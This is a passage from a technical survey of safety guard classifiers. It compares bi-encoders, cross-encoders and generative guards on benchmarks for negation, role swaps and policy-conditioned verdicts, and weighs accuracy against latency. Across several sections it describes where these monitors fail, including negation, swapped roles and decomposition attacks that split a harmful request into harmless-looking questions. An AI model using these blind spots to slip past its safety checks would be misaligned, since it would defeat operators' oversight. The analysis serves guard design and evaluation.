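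If δ = 0.02, each caption lies at most √0.04 = 0.2 from the neutral one, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product. The two captions are therefore at most 0.4 apart. A unit image vector can't give them scores that differ by more than the distance between them, so the binding margin is also at most 0.4. For any δ, this ceiling is 2√(2δ). If a model separates the two captions by only 30% of the ceiling, its margin here is at most 0.12.

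An encoder could handle paraphrases well without this closeness. It could place the paraphrase "a blue dog and a red car" near the correct caption and the swap "a blue car and a red dog" far from it. It would have to track grammar to do so, because all three captions contain the same words.

Two vectors that are close together may still contain the information needed to tell them apart. The ceiling limits how much two scores can differ when the score is a dot product, but a classifier trained on the vectors could in principle magnify a difference of 0.12 if that difference is consistent.

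### Eighteen encoders and SugarCrepe

Lo measured these distances in the text encoders of 18 existing models, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. In every model, the distance between swapped captions was about 25–35% of the ceiling. One common version of CLIP, for instance, placed them 0.24 apart under a ceiling of 0.94. Larger models tended to have both a larger distance and a higher ceiling, so the percentage hardly changed with size. The need to keep similar texts together therefore does not limit these models today.

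NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose further training included swapped captions, came closest to its ceiling, at 35%. It scored 76% on the swapped captions of the benchmark SugarCrepe, against 61% for the original CLIP. These results fit the theorem about training rewards, though NegCLIP also differs from the other fine-tuned models in its data and in how many parameters the training changed.

SugarCrepe gives a model a photograph, a correct caption and a near-miss. Lo compared the average distance between the two captions with the accuracy of 14 models, over 66,598 decisions:

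| How the near-miss differs | Average distance between captions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 0.27 | 65% |
| Two attributes swapped | 0.31 | 68% |
| A relation replaced | 0.34 | 70% |
| An attribute replaced | 0.41 | 83% |
| An object replaced | 0.49 | 93% |

The correlation between distance and accuracy is 0.99, but it comes from only five averages. Replacing an object also changes more of what the picture should show, which could make the task easier for other reasons. When the items were split into tenths by caption distance, accuracy rose steadily from 58% for the closest captions to 93% for the most distant. Across the 14 models, however, the correlation between distance and overall accuracy was 0.07, so distance did not predict which models were better.

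Lo concluded that today's models are limited by training incentives and the structure of the code (what the encoder adds up), not by dimension. Adding vectors for single words gives a binding margin of exactly zero. But if the encoder first multiplies the vectors for "red" and "car", and those for "blue" and "dog", and then adds the two products, swapping the colours changes the sum. For k such pairs, the margin is close to 2/k. In a simulation with eight pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the margin was 0.2493, close to the predicted 0.25. Networks that learned their own codes did worse than this random construction because they scored a pair with the right object and the wrong colour as a partial match.

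The argument that training incentives cause these losses is stronger than the argument that limited dimension does not. Lo proved that good vectors exist in 512 dimensions, but training may fail to find them, as it did on LIMIT. More dimensions might make them easier to find.

### Role swaps in text embeddings

Text encoders learn from different data, so they need their own tests. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) builds one from pairs of paraphrases, such as "The snake bites the tiger" and "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". A program turns the first sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and generates a new sentence, such as "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model fails if it puts the new sentence at least as close to the first as the paraphrase is.

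Across 29 embedding models, the failure rate was 21% for role swaps, 29% for added or removed negation, and 31% for antonyms. Guessing would fail half the time, so the vectors retain some information about roles. But a guard that got one in five role swaps wrong would be of little use for deciding who may see medical records.

In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tried to correct these losses by adding near-misses to the training of four bi-encoders. The near-misses were sentences with changed roles, negation or spatial relations. The vectors became better at separating negated and spatially altered sentences, but the gain for roles was less clear. On ordinary search, a standard ranking score fell by 8–9% for three small models and by 40% for a larger one.

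Ralev and colleagues explain this trade-off with Kang and colleagues' impossibility argument, which Lo showed needs extra assumptions. The loss may be partly due to the training set-up, since each added example used a sentence as its own correct match and so taught the model nothing about paraphrase. In the companion experiment that Lo cites, search quality stayed about the same as the share of swaps rose. A bi-encoder may therefore be able to learn roles with a smaller loss than Ralev and colleagues found.

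Their results for late interaction are more useful to a guard designer. In "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", every word has a close match in the other sentence, so ColBERT's best-match rule scored such pairs almost as high as identical sentences. A small transformer given the full grid of token similarities separated them much better, especially when it was trained together with the encoder. The two texts still went through the encoder separately, so the failure came largely from the best-match rule.

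### Negation and exclusion in search

A single negating word can reverse a rule. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests how models handle negation, using pairs of passages that differ in little else. In one pair, cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada" in one passage and "throughout" both countries in the other. Each passage has its own query, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. On this crossed test, a model that ignores the negation scores zero because it prefers the same passage both times, while random ranking scores 25%. Three people who each tried ten examples made no mistakes.

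Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models:

| Design | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoders | 6.5% (DPR) | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| Late interaction | 12.8% (ColBERTv2) | 19.8% (ColBERTv1) |
| Cross-encoders | 24.9% (a RoBERTa model) | 65.2% (Jina reranker v2) |
| Language models that rank both passages | 11.4% (Qwen2-1.5B) | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

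Joint readers have the highest scores, but the ranges overlap and the models differ in size and training. Two closely matched pairs allow a fairer comparison. RocketQA v2's bi-encoder and cross-encoder each have 85 million parameters and were trained on the same collection of web searches. They scored 7.8% and 22.4%. RepLlama, a bi-encoder, and RankLlama, a cross-encoder built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, scored 13.0% and 31.6%. Joint reading more than doubled the score in both pairs but left it near the level of guessing. The web searches used in training contain little negation, so training did little to teach either design to handle it.

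Training on NevIR helped every design. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised a bi-encoder's score from 11% to 50% and a cross-encoder's from 35% to 71%. Both models became much worse at ordinary search, although stopping the training earlier reduced the damage with little or no loss in NevIR score. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* that models learned NevIR faster from data balanced across types of negation.

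Exclusion is a related problem, as in a query about flowers, other than tulips, that grow in the Netherlands. *ExcluIR* (2024) tested such queries and found that search models with good scores on standard tests did poorly. Keyword methods failed almost completely, because they match the excluded word and return the documents that the user doesn't want.

Van den Elsen and colleagues then checked whether training on NevIR improves results on ExcluIR, and vice versa. Of the four models they tried, one per design, only the cross-encoder improved in both directions. They attribute this to its size and to its reading the query and document together. But Mistral-7B, which also reads them together and is about 30 times larger, did not improve, so neither property is enough to explain the result.

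A bi-encoder's vectors can also retain some trace of the negation even when its score is low. *NSFL* (2026) left the embeddings unchanged and altered only the scoring. For a negated query, it doubled the query's score for each document and subtracted the score of the same query without the negation. Suppose the plain query scores documents A and B at 0.80 and 0.77, and the negated query scores them at 0.79 and 0.78. The negated query still ranks A first, which is wrong. The new scores are 0.78 for A and 0.79 for B, so B ranks first. This scoring change raised NevIR scores by 19 to 25 points. The method requires identifying the plain version of the query, and a guard would have to do that for each rule.

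More recent results show that joint readers also miss negation when the two passages appear among other search results. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a weighted mix of three standard retrieval methods ordered 11% of NevIR pairs correctly. Reordering the top results with a cross-encoder raised this to 43%, and with the language model Qwen3-14B to 59%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table above, because the passages had to appear in the search results first.

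Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4 for how well it satisfied the query. When the two passages got different grades, the order was right 92% of the time. But for 27% of the queries they got the same grade, usually the top one, and the original search order broke the tie. A guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no such tie-breaker, so if it gives the same verdict on two texts that need different ones, it gets one of them wrong.

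### From search to guards

The results on roles come from search, similarity and image–caption models. It is plausible, but only an inference, that a guard with separate encoders would confuse Anna's permission with Carla's. A guard's task is harder than NevIR in that a guard usually compares its score with a fixed threshold, while a search model only needs to score the right passage slightly higher than the wrong one. Differences in topic can easily outweigh the small effect of a "not" on the guard's score. But the guard's task is easier in that an operator with a few fixed rules can train the guard on those rules, including their exceptions.

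*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) directly measured how LPG, a generative guard that reads jointly, handles negation. The paper took 182 cases that LPG had flagged as unsafe and replaced the violated rule with one that permits the same conduct, leaving everything else unchanged. LPG changed its verdict to "safe" in only 7.1% of cases, compared with 44.5% when the rule was absent altogether.

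Deleting the rule had more effect on LPG than reversing it, so LPG was not ignoring the policy. The gap suggests that a clause on the right topic often supports an "unsafe" verdict whether it forbids or permits the conduct. LPG can attend to every word of the rule, so separate encoding can't be the cause.

Training on paired examples is one way to make a guard sensitive to such words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose training data pairs harmful texts with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar wording, so that only the intent differs. More than 231,000 of its training records belong to a pair. These pairs reward the guard for using more than a message's topic. To teach it the difference between "may" and "may not" in a rule, a developer would also need pairs that keep the message fixed and reverse the rule.

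## Meta's comparison of three ways to score a request against options

In most of the comparisons so far, the joint reader and the separate encoder also differed in size or training. In October 2026, researchers at Meta AI avoided much of this problem by building three designs from the same language models and training them on the same kind of data. They studied System One models, a type of classifier that operators can use as guards and that the startup TypeSafe AI had named a month earlier.

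### System One decision models

A System One model receives a text and a set of options and returns a probability for each option, without generating text. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic judgment. Jev is TypeSafe's first model. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by TypeSafe's founder, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and lists guardrails and jailbreak detection among the uses. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with the guardrails of the software company Red Hat.

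A user sends Jev a "state", which is the text to judge, and questions about it. The user can ask for a choice from a list, a score on a rubric or the probability that a statement is true. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev evaluates each question in isolation against the same state. An operator could therefore send a message as the state and ask one question per policy clause.

It isn't publicly known whether Jev reads the state and the question jointly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that TypeSafe has not published the architecture. Roitman describes an encoder that takes in the state and the options as one sequence, which would be joint reading. But Roitman also writes that Jev encodes the state once and reuses the result for every question, which would mean it reads the state separately from the question. *COGNIT-Guard*'s classification of Jev as a cross-encoder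 is plausible but unconfirmed.

Laya, an open model from Convai Innovations, reads the question, options and state together, in that order. A marker precedes each option, and a small network turns the vector at each marker into a score. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives the input limit as 512 tokens, with 192 of them reserved for the question and options, so a policy of several pages would not fit. Joint reading also hasn't made Laya a reliable judge of which of two responses is better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), one version chose the response shown second on 1,037 of 1,500 pairs.

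Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision 1.0*, released six more open models, two encoders and four decoders, that all read the state, question and options together. On their benchmark, Jev scored 81%, their best model 77% and two versions of Laya 51% and 47%. Scores were lower on questions with interacting constraints, where Jev scored 66% and their best model 53%. An operator whose rules have several conditions should expect a similar drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues also caution that a model that writes no tokens isn't necessarily faster than a generative classifier that writes one.

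Contrastive Language Models (CLMs), such as the CLM-8B described earlier, are bi-encoders. Their training moves the vector of a state towards the vector of the action someone took in that state (*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, 2026).

### Three classifiers from each language model

In *MetaEncoder*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted language models of six sizes in three ways each. The bi-encoder picks the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the request's. The cross-encoder reads the request with one option at a time. The constrained decoder puts the request and all the options into one prompt, labels each option with a letter, and compares the probabilities of those letters as the next token.

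Cheng and colleagues trained the models on 10 million pairs of a request and an option and tested them on 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The cross-encoder was the most accurate at every size. The bi-encoder beat the constrained decoder at 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and the two performed about equally at larger sizes. They suggest that small language models struggle to answer with a letter when they can't write out their reasoning first.

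The cross-encoder's lead fits the results from search. The near-tie between the other two designs is more surprising, because a constrained decoder reads the request and options together. But Cheng and colleagues also included the options in the bi-encoder's request, which they found essential to making it competitive.

### What the bi-encoder reads jointly

One question in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, begins "Type I muscle fibres have the following characteristics:". The right option is "red, oxidative, slow contracting", and the wrong ones change the colour, metabolism or speed. If the request contains only the question, its vector must be near the right option's vector, even though the question doesn't indicate that the answer will be about those properties.

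When the request also lists the four options, attention can relate them to the question and to one another. The vector at the last token can then represent the option the model selects. A second pass encodes each option's text alone, as before, and the similarity score is needed only to match the selection to one of these encoded texts.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect by removing the list of options. Without it, accuracy fell from 78% to 41% on international law and from 54% to 42% on formal logic. On MMMU, a similar exam with images, including the list helped in 27 of 30 subjects and hurt in three, most of all in accounting, where it lowered accuracy from 55% to 50%. Some of the gain comes from the fact that exam questions are often incomplete without their options, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. A user's message is similarly incomplete when the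 right verdict depends on rules that the guard hasn't received.

Now suppose that a guard's request contains the operator's policy, the user's message and two possible verdicts, "allowed" and "violation". Let q be the vector of this request, and a and v the stored vectors of the two verdicts. The guard flags the message if q is closer to v than to a, which means

q · v − q · a = q · (v − a) > 0

Because the difference v − a is the same for every message and every policy, the guard is a linear classifier applied to a vector that comes from reading the policy and message together. Pham and colleagues' guard has the same form, with a linear classifier on the pooled vectors of a generative guard. The only difference is that here an encoder produces the classifier's weights from the words of the verdicts.

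So a guard of this kind reads the policy and message together but encodes the verdicts separately, as a bi-encoder would. The limits on binding from the previous section apply to it much less. When an encoder compresses "Anna may send Ben's records to Carla" before any message arrives, its vector has to keep every name and role that might matter later. This guard compresses the policy and message after they have interacted, so its vector only needs to keep the verdict.

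The same model would be an ordinary bi-encoder if the operator stored the policy clauses as options and left them out of the request.

The three designs in the Meta study differ in how the request interacts with the options, which for most guards are a few short labels. All three treat the request as a single sequence, so a policy inside it would interact fully with the message. The cross-encoder's lead therefore doesn't measure the benefit of reading a policy with a message.

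### A second comparison on a frozen model

Panchal (2026), in *FunDM*, provides exact figures for what separate reading costs when the options carry much of the content. He kept the language model Qwen3-8B frozen, trained three kinds of small scoring module on its vectors, and changed what the model read together. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question:

| What the model read in one sequence | Accuracy across the three modules |
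|---|---|
| The question alone, and each option alone | 16% |
| The question with one option at a time | 34–37% |
| The question with all the options | 32–33% |

Joint reading doubled the accuracy with every module. Reading one option at a time was slightly better than reading the whole list, but it used an average of 842 tokens per question, compared with 180. The frozen model scored 45% when Panchal took its answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the knowledge was present but not usable from the separate vectors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to separate encoding, because nobody had trained the frozen model to summarise a text in one vector, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained their whole network to do so.

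Panchal's results also include a task closer to a guard's. Each item in BoolQ is a passage with a yes/no question about it. The request contains both the passage and the question, and the options are only "yes" and "no". A CLM that Panchal had trained further scored 82% on BoolQ and 18% on MMLU-Pro, while his own joint reader scored 87% and 43%. The gap was 5 points on BoolQ, where the relation that mattered was within the request, and 24 points on MMLU-Pro, where it was between the request and the option. The size of this change is only suggestive, because guessing gives 50% on BoolQ and little more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, and the two models were also trained differently.

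But putting the relation inside the request isn't enough. Panchal also trained CLM-type modules from scratch on science and medical exam questions, and they scored 38% on BoolQ, worse than random guessing.

### Latency and stored vectors

Cheng and colleagues timed the three designs on an H100 GPU, using models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and options of 64 and 256 tokens. The bi-encoder's time per request stayed nearly constant as they added options, because the option vectors were already stored. The time for the cross-encoder and the constrained decoder grew with the square of the number of options.

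For the constrained decoder, this growth occurs because tokens in each option attend to all the earlier options. The cross-encoder's curve probably results partly from Cheng and colleagues' decision to pack all the options into one long pass. Separate passes would take time proportional to the number of options.

The bi-encoder's curve stays flat only if the request leaves out the list of options, but its high accuracy requires including the list. Listing a hundred options of 256 tokens each adds 25,600 tokens to the request, so the bi-encoder must process about as much text as the constrained decoder. The list is left out when the same model searches large collections. An operator with only a few verdicts gains little from the flat curve, because the policy and the message make up nearly all of the text.

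In Panchal's timings, the released CLM was faster than his joint reader only when its option vectors were stored in advance. Without storage, the CLM had to encode every option of every question, and it answered 17 questions a second to the joint reader's 38. In a separate run, loading all the option vectors in advance raised the CLM's speed from 14 to 32 questions a second, while the joint reader answered 21. Few exam systems could do this because the options change with each question, but a guard could because it chooses from the same set of verdicts for every message.

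The decision-task template for MetaEncoder, the model that Cheng and colleagues went on to build, puts the text to judge before the criteria, so an operator can't reuse the computation for a policy from one message to the next. If the policy came first, the operator could reuse that computation, as with generative guards.

### How to word the stored options

Since the model has already read the options in the request, the stored vectors could in principle represent only the letters A to D. Cheng and colleagues tried this on MMLU with two versions of MetaEncoder, v0 and v1:

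| Stored option | v0 | v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 65% | 48% |
| Description only | 75% | 83% |
| Letter and description | 78% | 84% |

The bi-encoder is much better at matching meanings than at working out what a letter such as "C" refers to. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, since the usual format never stores the letter alone. A guard's labels are easier than letters in that "violation" means roughly the same thing in every request, unlike "C". Still, storing a description adds almost no overhead. For yes/no questions, Cheng and colleagues follow each answer with an explanation of what it means, because they consider "True" uninformative on its own.

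### JevBench, reasoning and crossed tests

MetaEncoder has 30 billion parameters. Version v1 trained all of them, while v0 trained a small set of added ones. Cheng and colleagues compared both versions with four other models on JevBench, a set of 231 decisions in which each item defines its own task and labels:

| Model | Design | Original | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEncoder v1 | Bi-encoder | 100% | 100% | 69% |
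| MetaEncoder v0 | Bi-encoder | 94% | 100% | 74% |
| OpenJev | Cross-encoder | 99% | 100% | 77% |
| Jev-Omni | Constrained decoder | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| WeMM-Embedding | Bi-encoder for search | 63% | 98% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Bi-encoder for search | 64% | 94% | 43% |

The cross-encoder scores highest on the hard items, but it leads v1 by only nine questions out of the 111 that the published scores imply. These models are also built on different language models, so the table is weaker evidence about architecture than the study that used shared ones. The two search models are bi-encoders like MetaEncoder but score low on the hard items, which indicates that MetaEncoder's results depend on more than its design.

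Written reasoning affected accuracy more than the choice between a bi-encoder and a constrained decoder. Muse-Glimmer, the language model from which Meta built MetaEncoder, scored 49% on MMMU when it had to choose a letter immediately and 72% when it reasoned first. Cheng and colleagues then added Muse-Glimmer's reasoning to the request given to MetaEncoder v0. Accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, or to 68% when they removed the final answer from the reasoning. The remaining text could still reveal the answer, so the 68% may overstate the reasoning's contribution. A guard that must work through several exceptions in a policy might benefit similarly, but writing the reasoning would take extra time.

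Most of these tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and a wrong answer on MMLU may only mean that the model lacked the relevant fact. NaturalBench is more informative about relations. It pairs two images with two yes/no questions, and the answer to each question flips between the images. When the flips go in opposite directions, the pattern is the same as with the tutor and the pharmacy, and separate scoring again can't exceed 75%. MetaEncoder v1, which reads the image and question together and stores only "yes" and "no", scored 83%.

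NaturalBench doesn't test safety, however, and the safety sets that Cheng and colleagues used aren't crossed. MetaEncoder scored 89% on HateCheck, a test of hate speech detection, and 70% on Aegis 2.0, a collection of safe and unsafe messages. Each set applies one standard throughout, so a guard could do well on it without comparing a message with a policy. ContractNLI is closer to applying a policy, since the task is to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. MetaEncoder scored 57% on it, even though the request included both the contract and the statement.

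## GLiNER Guard: the same encoder with labels read jointly and separately

Meta's study used shared language models but few safety tests. In *GLiNER Guard* (May 2026), Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin trained two versions of one small classifier, which allows a similar comparison on safety data. The joint version reads a message and the label names as one sequence, while the separate version encodes the message and the label names independently and compares the resulting vectors. GLiNER Guard is a different system from GLiGuard, the encoder described earlier, although its paper also shortens its name to "GLiGuard".

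Both versions start from mmBERT-small, a multilingual encoder with 22 layers and vectors of 384 numbers, and each has about 146 million parameters. Minko and colleagues trained them with the same settings on the same 467,273 examples. The examples cover up to six tasks: whether a message is safe, what kind of attack or harm it contains, the user's intent and tone, and any personal data such as names and addresses. Hivetrace's *GLiNER Guard* model card lists 102 labels across these tasks. The two versions differ mainly in how the labels enter the model.

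### How labels enter each version

In the joint version, the labels come before the message in the same sequence. Minko and colleagues took this design from GLiNER2, a general-purpose model for classifying text and finding names in it. *GLiGuard* adapts the same parent model and spells out the steps:

1. The program writes the name of the task, then each label with a special marker in front of it, then the message.
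2. The encoder processes the whole sequence. Attention lets the vector at the marker for "unsafe" take in information from the message and from the other labels.
3. A small network turns each marker's vector into one number.
4. For a task with one right answer, such as safe or unsafe, the model converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. For harm categories, each label gets its own probability, so one message can fall into several.

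The separate version encodes the message and the labels with the same network, but in different passes. It projects the results into a shared space and scores each label by how well its vector matches the message's. As with any bi-encoder, the label vectors don't depend on the message, so the operator can compute them once and store them. The joint version must reprocess the labels for each message.

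Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2026), in *The Million-Label NER*, measured how much time this label caching saves. Their models find mentions of people, places and other entities in a text, and the labels are the types of entity. The table shows texts processed per second by their small models on an H100 GPU:

| Number of labels | Joint | Separate, labels encoded each time | Separate, label vectors stored |
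|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| 16 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| 128 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 15.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 14.3 |

With 16 labels, about as many as a typical list of harm categories, caching makes the separate model 1.3 times as fast as the joint one. With 1,024 labels it is about 100 times as fast. (The paper's headline figure of 130 compares the joint model with an even smaller separate one.)

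The separate version of GLiNER Guard was slightly faster than the joint version when handling one request at a time on an A100 GPU, processing 54 requests per second compared with 51. Minko and colleagues don't report how many labels this test used or whether caching was on, so the result doesn't show how much time caching could save with all 102 labels. They tested only the joint version under heavy traffic, where it handled up to 194 requests per second.

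### A tie on the safety benchmarks

The two versions also have nearly the same F1 on safety tests, here in percent:

| Test | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 75.7 | 74.4 |
| StrongReject, harmful requests | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| PolyGuard, prompts in many languages | 66.2 | 69.5 |
| PolyGuard, responses in many languages | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| Average | 73.8 | 74.3 |

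Minko and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. They also give two different scores for the joint version on PolyGuard responses, 48.5 and 49.1. This difference is larger than the half-point gap between the averages, so the averages are effectively tied.

The paper doesn't specify whether the response items include the request that led to the response. The usage example on hivetrace's model card passes the model a single message. If the items contain only the response, this test can't measure how well either version judges an exchange. If they contain both, the separate version still reads the request and response together, because it encodes only the labels separately. Either way, we can't infer from the tie whether a guard could encode a request and its response separately without losing accuracy.

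### What a fixed list of labels can hide

The rules never change in these benchmarks, so the tie cannot show whether a guard loses anything by reading its rules separately.

Write the joint version's score for label *l* and message *x* as f(l, x), and the separate version's as g(l) · h(x), where g and h are the vectors it computes for the label and the message. During training and testing, the label "unsafe" always has the same wording and roughly the same meaning. So f("unsafe", x) depends only on x. In the separate version, g("unsafe") is a constant vector, so the score is a linear classifier on h(x), as with the stored verdicts described earlier. Both versions can therefore learn a single-text judgment for each label. (By the earlier argument about policy clauses, 384 dimensions are ample for 102 labels.)

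If Minko and colleagues had replaced the word "unsafe" with a nonsense word throughout training and testing, each version could still have learned which messages go with that word and would probably have scored about the same. High scores on these tests are therefore no evidence that a guard uses the meaning of its labels.

A benchmark with one fixed policy is like the earlier example without the pharmacy's row. A guard can get the tutor's row right by learning to flag questions about doses, without reading the system prompt. None of the five safety tests adds a second policy that reverses the verdicts on the same messages.

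### Labels outside the guard's training

Minko and colleagues also tested both versions on tasks with unfamiliar labels, which a model can't solve by memorizing one classifier per label. In Banking77, a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 kinds. The joint version's accuracy was 0.08, while the separate version's was 0.01, the same as guessing. In SST-2, a model decides whether a text is positive or negative. The joint version scored 0.62 and the separate version scored 0.50, which is about what guessing gives.

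The joint version therefore seems to gain some ability to apply new labels by reading them with the text, while the separate version shows no measurable ability to do so. But the joint version still misclassifies 92% of Banking77, so its ability is very limited.

Neither version is clearly better at extraction, where the model marks the relevant words in a text. On a Russian-language test of personal data, the joint version had an F1 of 74.6 for names and the separate version 63.7, before rule-based clean-up. That test has only 70 examples for names, so much of the gap could be chance. On the other half of the same benchmark, which mixes types of personal data across nine settings such as banking and recruitment, the separate version led 46.0 to 35.4. It also led 14.7 to 13.6 on CrossNER, which uses entity types from five unfamiliar fields.

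Training made a much larger difference than architecture. Minko and colleagues built a third version, Omni, which also reads labels jointly. They started from GLiNER2, which had already been trained to handle many kinds of label, and trained it on the same guard data. Omni scored 0.59 on Banking77. The two joint versions are therefore 51 percentage points apart, compared with 7 points between the joint and separate versions that share a backbone. Omni is somewhat larger and has a different backbone, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

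Separate encoders can also handle new labels after broader training. Stepanov and colleagues trained theirs on 8 million texts that GPT-4o had annotated with a wide range of entity types. Their largest model scored 61.5% on a set of unfamiliar fields, and an older joint model scored 60.9%. They say the scores are close because a label like "person" means much the same in any text, so an encoder loses little by reading it alone. They suspect that joint reading helps when an entity's type depends heavily on its context, and give two datasets as examples. On HarveyNER, the joint models scored 17–19% and the separate ones 11–15%, but on FabNER the two designs scored about the same.

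Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 classification datasets, including Banking77, without training any of them on those datasets. Three pairs of models come from the same family and have similar sizes, but one member of each pair encodes the text and the label separately and the other reads them jointly. Their average F1 over all classes was:

| Model family | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
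| GTE, built on ModernBERT-base | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Joint reading brought little or no benefit in the two small pairs but a large benefit at 8 billion parameters. GLiNER Guard is smaller than any of the Qwen3 models, so its tie between joint and separate reading may not hold for larger guards. On the three intent datasets, which include Banking77, the best separate encoder averaged 0.65 and the best joint reader 0.70, so separate encoding can't be the main reason for GLiNER Guard's score of 0.01. Its narrow training is a better explanation.

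Even these labels are mostly topics, sentiments and intents, whose meaning is clear without the text. None of these tests includes a policy clause with exceptions, which is harder to summarize in advance.

Minko and colleagues recommend the separate version for label sets that are large, differ between customers or change often, because the operator can store the label vectors. According to hivetrace's card, the separate version can also handle custom labels. Creating a vector for a new label takes little compute, but the Banking77 result suggests that the vector may be useless. Minko and colleagues also recommend Omni for custom policies, which fits their results better.

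### Small encoders and larger generative guards

GLiNER Guard trails the best generative guards. Omni averaged 76.9 on the five safety tests, while YuFeng-XGuard, a generative guard with 8 billion parameters, averaged 86.4. The gap was widest on PolyGuard responses, where Omni scored 58.9 and YuFeng-XGuard scored 79.2. Minko and colleagues say Omni is weak on responses because compact encoders accept only short inputs and don't generate text.

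Other encoders do better on responses, so neither of these general properties of encoders can be the whole cause. GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, averaged 82.7 on four response benchmarks. It was compared with six generative guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters, and only one scored higher, at 84.1. On short texts, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and that guard took 426.

While training GLiGuard, Fastino Labs shuffled the labels at every step, dropped each one with a probability of 15% and sometimes removed whole tasks. This prepares the model for different selections of labels, but each label keeps its meaning, so training still doesn't require the model to follow a definition closely. The architecture allows new definitions, but the paper leaves testing other label schemes to future work.

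Some of GLiGuard's errors came from benchmarks that omit either the request or the response. Aegis 2.0 contains fragments such as "Yes, that is the one" that annotators marked as unsafe because of the surrounding conversation. The guard receives only the fragment, so no architecture could recover the reason for the label. Deployment can impose the same limit. GLiGuard can read a request with its response, but a Mozilla wrapper described in *gli guard* accepts only a single string, so an operator who wants a verdict on the exchange must join the two texts first.

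Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, compared encoders with language models acting as safety judges. They trained two encoders from the Ettin family on up to 563,216 pairs of question and answer, using the majority verdict of seven judges as the label. They then tested the encoders on 42,899 new pairs, which they produced by attacking four recent models in four ways:

| Judge | F1 | Harmful items missed |
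|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.77 | 21% |
| SorryBench judge (runs on GPT-4o mini) | 0.71 | 11% |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.55 | 42% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 0.45 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 0.39 | 66% |

On the same machine, the smaller encoder judged 63 pairs per second one at a time, and Llama Guard 4 judged 1.1. These speed results are more reliable than the accuracy results, because the test labels describe only the original prompts, not the responses. A guard could therefore lose credit for correctly calling an exchange safe when the model refused a harmful request. The published scores also imply that only about 5% of the test pairs counted as harmful, which is low for benchmarks about harmful requests, and the paper doesn't explain why.

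The encoders had trouble with decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into four harmless-looking questions and then ask the model to combine the answers. The smaller encoder missed 51% of these attacks and the larger one missed 12%. The encoders received only the final question and answer, and any guard would have the same difficulty with that input. Jeon and colleagues call the difficulty a fundamental limitation of encoders, but an encoder with a long enough window could read the whole conversation.

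### Does a guard need to reason?

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. GuardReasoner is a generative guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and its public training data contain 127,465 examples with both. Na trained Llama-3.2-1B on the reasoning and verdicts, and separately on the verdicts alone. Over three runs each, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. GuardReasoner's own release, which uses the same base model and a longer training procedure, scored 82.05, so reasoning and longer training together added at most about 0.6 points over training on verdicts alone.

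Na then trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the verdicts alone. It reads the prompt and response together and has three fixed outputs: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. Its F1 score was 82.90, with a standard deviation of 0.26 over three runs, and it used about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation. When Na set both guards to flag 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Operators who can't tolerate many false alarms would notice that difference more than the one in F1.

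Unlike GLiNER Guard, LeanGuard takes neither label names nor an operator's policy as input. It still matched a guard that reasons at length, which is strong evidence that a guard can do well on these benchmarks without reading a policy. LeanGuard does read the request with the response, so its results don't show how much the relation between them matters.

Na suggests that the result may arise because current benchmarks are too easy to reward reasoning, or because moderation doesn't need it. Two measurements support the view that the verdicts on these tests are simple. When the reasoning guard regenerated its reasoning, the majority verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. A single direction in the encoder's vector space separated harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.93.

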